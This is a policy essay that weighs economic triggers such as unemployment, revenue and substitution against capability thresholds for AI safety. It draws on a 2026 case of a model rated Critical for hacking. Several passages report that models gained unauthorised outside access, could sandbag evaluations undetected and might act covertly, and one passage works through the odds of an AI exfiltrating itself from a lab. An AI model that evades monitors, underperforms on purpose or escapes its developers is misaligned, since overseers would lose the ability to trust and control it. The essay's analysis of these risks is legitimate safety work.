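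For now, taxes on AI would raise little compared with the cost of the largest plans for spending the revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested funding a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. A 10% tax on Anthropic's worldwide revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would raise about $6.8 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each American adult. A tax on AI use also falls as heavily on a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes as on a firm that uses it to replace its staff.

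### How many jobs has AI taken?

Blake wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment. The official unemployment rate can't show how much AI has contributed, because the survey it is based on doesn't establish why employers cut jobs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that two senators, one from each party, were pressing for better figures, and that experts thought changes in people's tasks might matter more than mass unemployment.

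The most quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The 2026 figure was 21% of all announced cuts. Even if all 142,393 people were unemployed at the same time, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

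New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to the mass layoffs they report to the state. Giella found that in the following year no employer's notice had cited AI. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The figures from layoff announcements and state notices cover different places and kinds of layoff, but employers are also addressing different audiences. Investors may like to hear about automation in an announcement, while a notice to the state might attract attention from regulators and angry politicians.

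California's act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires more detail. An employer whose mass layoff is substantially due to AI must state how many jobs the AI is replacing, which functions it will take over and what type of system it is. Governor Newsom signed the act on 30 September. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date, though the text of the act does not set one. The rules cover layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 staff, so an employer could avoid them by keeping layoffs below 50 in any 30-day period.

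Two other proposals would require regular reports.

- U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), the bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would have listed companies and federal agencies report every quarter. They would count layoffs, new hires, retraining and vacancies left unfilled, wherever the reason was substantially AI. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. The Senate text sets no penalty for a false report.
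- New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that may require yearly reports from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

### AI or the business cycle?

Even an honest employer may be unable to say how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff. Calls fall by 20% in a recession, and new software lets each person handle 25% more of them. The centre now needs 80 / 1.25 = 64 people, so 36 lose their jobs. If managers calculate the effect of the recession first, they attribute 20 losses to it and 16 to AI. If they calculate the effect of the software first, they attribute 20 to AI and 16 to the recession. Both calculations are correct, so managers can choose the one that suits them.

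Firms also tend to reorganise in bad times. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the United States lost routine jobs, many of which machines could do, mostly around recessions. AI may similarly make a job replaceable years before a fall in sales prompts the employer to cut it.

Taxes and benefits tied to the cause of a layoff can distort employers' answers further. An employer facing a tax on AI layoffs would blame the economy. A sympathetic employer would blame AI if doing so got laid-off workers extra help. The United States used to run a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, which required the government to certify that trade was a cause. A proposal Anthropic described in 2025 would create a similar programme for automation, initially with about $700 million a year. That is about $4,900 for each person in Challenger's 2026 count, before subtracting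 the cost of deciding who qualifies.

The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues for expanding programmes that help all unemployed workers, including those who can't prove that AI took their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours better support for people who lose a job "for any reason". This is the better rule for income support, because unemployed workers have the same bills to pay however they lost their jobs. The cause still matters for retraining, since training someone for an occupation that AI is about to take over is little use.

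### Young people who are never hired

A firm can cut its staff without laying anyone off by not replacing people who leave. This harms people looking for their first job, who are not counted in layoff notices or announced cuts.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Anthropic cites in its framework. The study used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. Rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring, especially of programmers, may explain part of the result if firms responded by cutting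 junior posts first.

By contrast, the Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. But a survey of people who have jobs is likely to miss people who were never hired. Both studies also predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

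A fall in employment of the size found in the Stanford study would hardly show in the national unemployment rate. Perhaps 2.7 million Americans aged 22 to 25 work or look for work in the most exposed fifth of occupations. If 13% of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, too little to trigger even the fastest test in the 2025 bill. Some would instead stay at university or stop looking for work, and the rate would not count them.

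Earlier drafts of California's SB 951, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required an employer to notify the state when it stopped hiring for a role because of AI, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for not doing so. The final act only requires a state report on the subject by January 2028. The Hawley–Warner bill would count unfilled vacancies, but only for posts that someone had occupied in the previous quarter, so a growing company that once would have hired 200 graduates and now hires none could truthfully report zero.

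A separate trigger for young workers would help, but an ordinary survey includes too few of them to support one. If a monthly survey included 1,000 young people in occupations exposed to AI and 8% were unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points. Payroll records cover far more people, and a government could use them to compare hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed and unexposed occupations each quarter. Anyone who had never held a job would still need a payment that doesn't depend on past wages. Anthropic proposes such a payment when unemployment reaches 10%, which would be much too late for this group.

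## Whether economic measures respond too late to the dangers

A trigger set at 10% unemployment comes too late for a graduate who can't find a first job. The delay could be even longer for a danger such as AI that can break into hospitals' computers, because that AI might exist before unemployment has risen at all. These delays are an argument against using economic measures as safety triggers.

1. Some severe harms need only a narrow ability.
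2. Economic measures need AI to have broad abilities, become cheap enough to use, and find employers or customers who use it.
3. Developers use their strongest models before selling them.

Therefore, an economic trigger fires after the danger already exists.

The argument also assumes that AI becomes dangerous before it meets the economic threshold. If AI learned to do most office work in 2027 but could not break into a well-defended network until 2035, it might meet an economic threshold years before that danger existed. Whether economic measures respond too late therefore depends on the order in which AI acquires its abilities, and the best evidence about that order so far comes from hacking.

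### Astra's hacking ability

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when a person gives it only a goal. Neither condition depends on the model's cost, its earnings or the work it replaces.

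On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, still in development, had reached its Critical level for cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and released it to a limited group of organisations two days later.

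Astra was not yet on sale when OpenAI made that decision. Its economic effect was still unknown at launch, when Fried (2026) wrote in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that it remained to be seen how well the model could do advanced work in the real world. A trigger based on a full year of sales could not have taken effect before September 2027, thirteen months after OpenAI began taking precautions.

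The hacking ability would hardly have counted under a labour-substitution definition either. The United States has about 180,000 information security analysts, roughly 0.1% of its workers. A system that outperformed all of them but no other workers would fall far short of "most" work, which means more than half.

In 2026, models being tested at several organisations also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic acknowledges this about its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

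Astra only partly supports the first premise, because it is excellent at mathematics and programming as well as hacking, and some of that breadth may help it hack. The case shows that a dangerous ability can come before large economic effects, but not that a system with only one skill would be dangerous.

Precautions are meant to prevent harm, so their trigger has to respond to the ability to do harm, even though that ability doesn't always lead to harm. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

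In biology, Astra was still below the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for dangerous biological ability, three of them new, and Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all four. On one, which asks a model to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Astra had therefore reached the Critical level for one danger while remaining below it for another, so no single date for the arrival of AGI, however defined, could have matched when each danger reached that level.

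### How long employers take

Even after AI becomes good enough for a job, employers may take years to use it. If AI could do 60% of all paid work, and each year employers handed over a tenth of the automatable work that people still did, AI would take about 17 years to reach half of all paid work. If employers handed over half of the remainder each year, it would take about two years and seven months. If AI could do only 45% of paid work, a trigger set at half would never fire, however dangerous the AI was.

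Past technologies have been closer to the slow case. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after the first power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, partly because factories had to change their layout to benefit from them.

AI is spreading faster than that, but unevenly. In 2024, Anthropic launched a test version of computer use, which lets AI operate a computer as a person would. When Astra came out two years later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that this was still not a mainstream way of working for most people. The delay was partly because the early versions often failed, not only because employers were slow to adopt them. In mid-2025, only about 9% of American firms told the Census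 Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. That figure predates the much better agents of 2026, and it counts a firm in which one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated half its work.

Revenue can respond much sooner than employment. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that businesses always take decades to adopt new technology. A low enough revenue trigger could fire quickly, but it would also fire for many harmless products.

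The developer can add to the delay. OpenAI held Astra back to add safeguards, and limited the first release partly because it needed more computing power to serve such a large model. If a developer keeps a model off the market because it is dangerous, the economic evidence arrives later because of that danger.

### Models that customers can't buy

OpenAI's staff used Astra before its customers did. According to the system card, models based on Astra had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made them more widely available inside the company as coding agents. Other developers also use AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk of AI agents inside these companies operating outside their developers' control. In August, Anthropic said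 it was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal system, Model 2, that seemed to be more powerful than its top Mythos model, and that the company had no plan to release it. A test based on the revenue from each model would score Model 2 at zero for as long as it stayed unreleased.

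Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights two comparisons between the unreleased Model 2 and Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. The research test may be noisy, because the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might be keeping Model 2 private because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals.

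The third premise is therefore true of at least some important models, but the head start may be short. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. Four weeks matters a great deal if someone could steal the model or it could escape in that time, but very little if the danger comes only from millions of people using it.

### Economic tests that don't wait for sales

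The argument that economic measures respond too late is much weaker against tests of whether a system could replace workers, because these can be run before employers buy software, retrain managers or dismiss anyone. Evaluators could have given Astra a sample of professional tasks in August, before anyone could buy it, just as OpenAI gave it hacking tests.

The sufficient-AGI test relied on a profit forecast, which can also be made before any sales. But such a forecast does not help with a model that the company does not intend to release.

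A test of potential substitution can still respond late because it covers many kinds of work. If the threshold is half of all paid work, a system's ability to attack a power grid counts for almost nothing until the system can also do bookkeeping, teaching and much else. Evaluators could avoid this delay by testing one occupation, for example by asking whether an AI system can do the work of a professional security researcher without help. Such a test would probably have given early warning about Astra. It would be a capability test expressed in terms of a job, much like the laboratories' thresholds for automated AI research.

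The objection therefore refutes the general claim that economic tests respond too late. Tests based on revenue, past profit or realised substitution are likely to be late for many dangers. A test of potential substitution is late only if it requires much broader capabilities than the danger does.

### What paid work reveals about reliability

Paid work also provides evidence that short tests miss. An employer soon finds out if an AI system forgets an instruction, invents a figure or gives up when a file is missing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar point about METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. No model in the comparison succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's tasks, which were more like real work.

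Those models are now old, and agents have become far more capable. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to recreate, without seeing the original code. But an agent recreating a program can compare its version with the original, while a manager who asks for a plan to enter the Brazilian market has nothing to compare the plan with. Astra still met only 65% of the requirements in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work.

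How reliable an AI system must be to be dangerous depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure costs the attacker a few dollars and goes unnoticed. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A bookkeeping program that got 5% of invoices right would be worthless. An AI system could therefore be dangerous long before it was reliable enough to do paid work.

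Suppose an AI system is trying to copy itself out of a laboratory unnoticed. The plan has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step alerts the staff. If the system succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of working. For a danger like this, poor performance at long office projects is therefore reassuring, and a sudden improvement would be a useful warning.

Safety evaluators should pay attention to paid work, as the objection says. They could do so without waiting for a market, by giving an AI long, messy projects before its release and grading the results as an employer would.

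### Dangers that are economic

Some dangers come from wealth itself. If one company's AI earned a tenth of the world's income, the company could buy its competitors, finance political campaigns and make governments depend on its taxes. Profit measures this kind of power fairly directly, whereas a test score doesn't. Two companies with equally capable models might have very different amounts of power if one had most of the customers.

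A rule that first applies when a company's profit reaches $1 trillion may come too late, because the company could by then spend heavily on lobbying for its repeal. One percent of that profit would be $10 billion, more than twice what all organisations together spent on lobbying the US federal government in 2024. The threshold should be much lower, or the company should accept its obligations while they are still unlikely to cost it anything, as the Windfall Clause proposes.

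Profit also doesn't measure power that a company gains by means other than sales. An AI system that could disable another country's defences would give its owner great influence even if the owner sold nothing. Governments worried about concentrated power need to watch both companies' profits and the dangerous abilities of their AI systems.

### Capability tests make mistakes too

A capability test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a software flaw from 2023 and asked for a working attack. Astra failed, then used a different flaw that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the model's perfect score, and it based the Critical rating partly on experts' tests against real software.

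Such false alarms can be worth accepting. Suppose that delaying a model costs its developer $500 million, while releasing it without safeguards would cause $20 billion of damage if it is Critical. By the rule *p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*), delay is the better choice once the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2.4%. With numbers like these, OpenAI's decision to act when it "cannot rule out" the Critical level is sensible. The same standard would be a poor basis for ending a licence, because a developer can rarely rule out anything about a new model.

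Tests can also miss a danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI saw this mostly in trials where it told the model to evade its monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities by choice. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have produced it on purpose.

Methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control are even less settled. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training merely taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks.

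An outside review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on these methods. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

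They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

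If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect when it no longer holds. The company's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related weakness, that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes.

Economic measures would not have filled this gap. Anthropic's revenue rose enormously in the year to September, while METR still judged the risk from July's models to be low. A revenue trigger might have fired during that year without any corresponding danger, and it could fail to fire for a more dangerous model that Anthropic used only internally. It is better to improve unreliable capability tests and combine them with realistic work trials and records of what models do inside the company.

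### Which triggers had Astra met?

By December 2026, Astra had met some of the proposed and actual triggers but not others. In several cases, the answer is unknown.

| Trigger | Had it fired for Astra? | Evidence | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour substitution: outperform people at most paid work | Probably not | 65% of requirements in Epoch AI's trial, and no physical work | Nobody formally; Brockman gave a personal opinion |
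| Cost: do every task at or below the human cost | No | Astra cost several times as much as people on ARC-AGI-3 | Nobody formally; the answer follows from ARC Prize's figures |
| Profit: able to earn $100 billion | Unknown | Astra's own profit is unknown | Nobody; Microsoft and OpenAI had dropped the AGI clause |
| Capability: 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | Unknown | Their paper scored GPT-5, not Astra | Nobody |
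| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Yes, on 1 September | Benchmarks and experts' tests on real software | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Critical level for biology | No | Below the provisional threshold on all four tests | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement | Apparently not | OpenAI's launch summary mentions the Critical level only for hacking | OpenAI |
| EU and Californian compute thresholds | Almost certainly | A training run on more than 100,000 chips | OpenAI applies the tests first; whether regulators have checked is unknown |
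| Realised substitution: half of paid work handed to AI | No | AI had not caused widespread unemployment by October; the number of jobs Astra has replaced is unknown | Nobody |

The compute entry is a rough estimate, and OpenAI would know the exact figure. If each of 100,000 chips did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training run would have passed the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and California's in less than 12 days.

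OpenAI also made the decision about hacking, under rules it had written itself. It arranged outside tests by the security company Irregular and submitted Astra to the US government for review. But Brockman declined to tell reporters how the government's process worked, so the public can't judge how much difference the review made.

Mowshowitz expects laboratories to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls below a threshold, and to rewrite the threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. OpenAI's early action on Astra fits the first expectation. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a rule set in advance is meant to limit what a company can later justify to itself. In August, when Astra had no sales to audit, an outside evaluator with full access could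 have applied OpenAI's two conditions for hacking.
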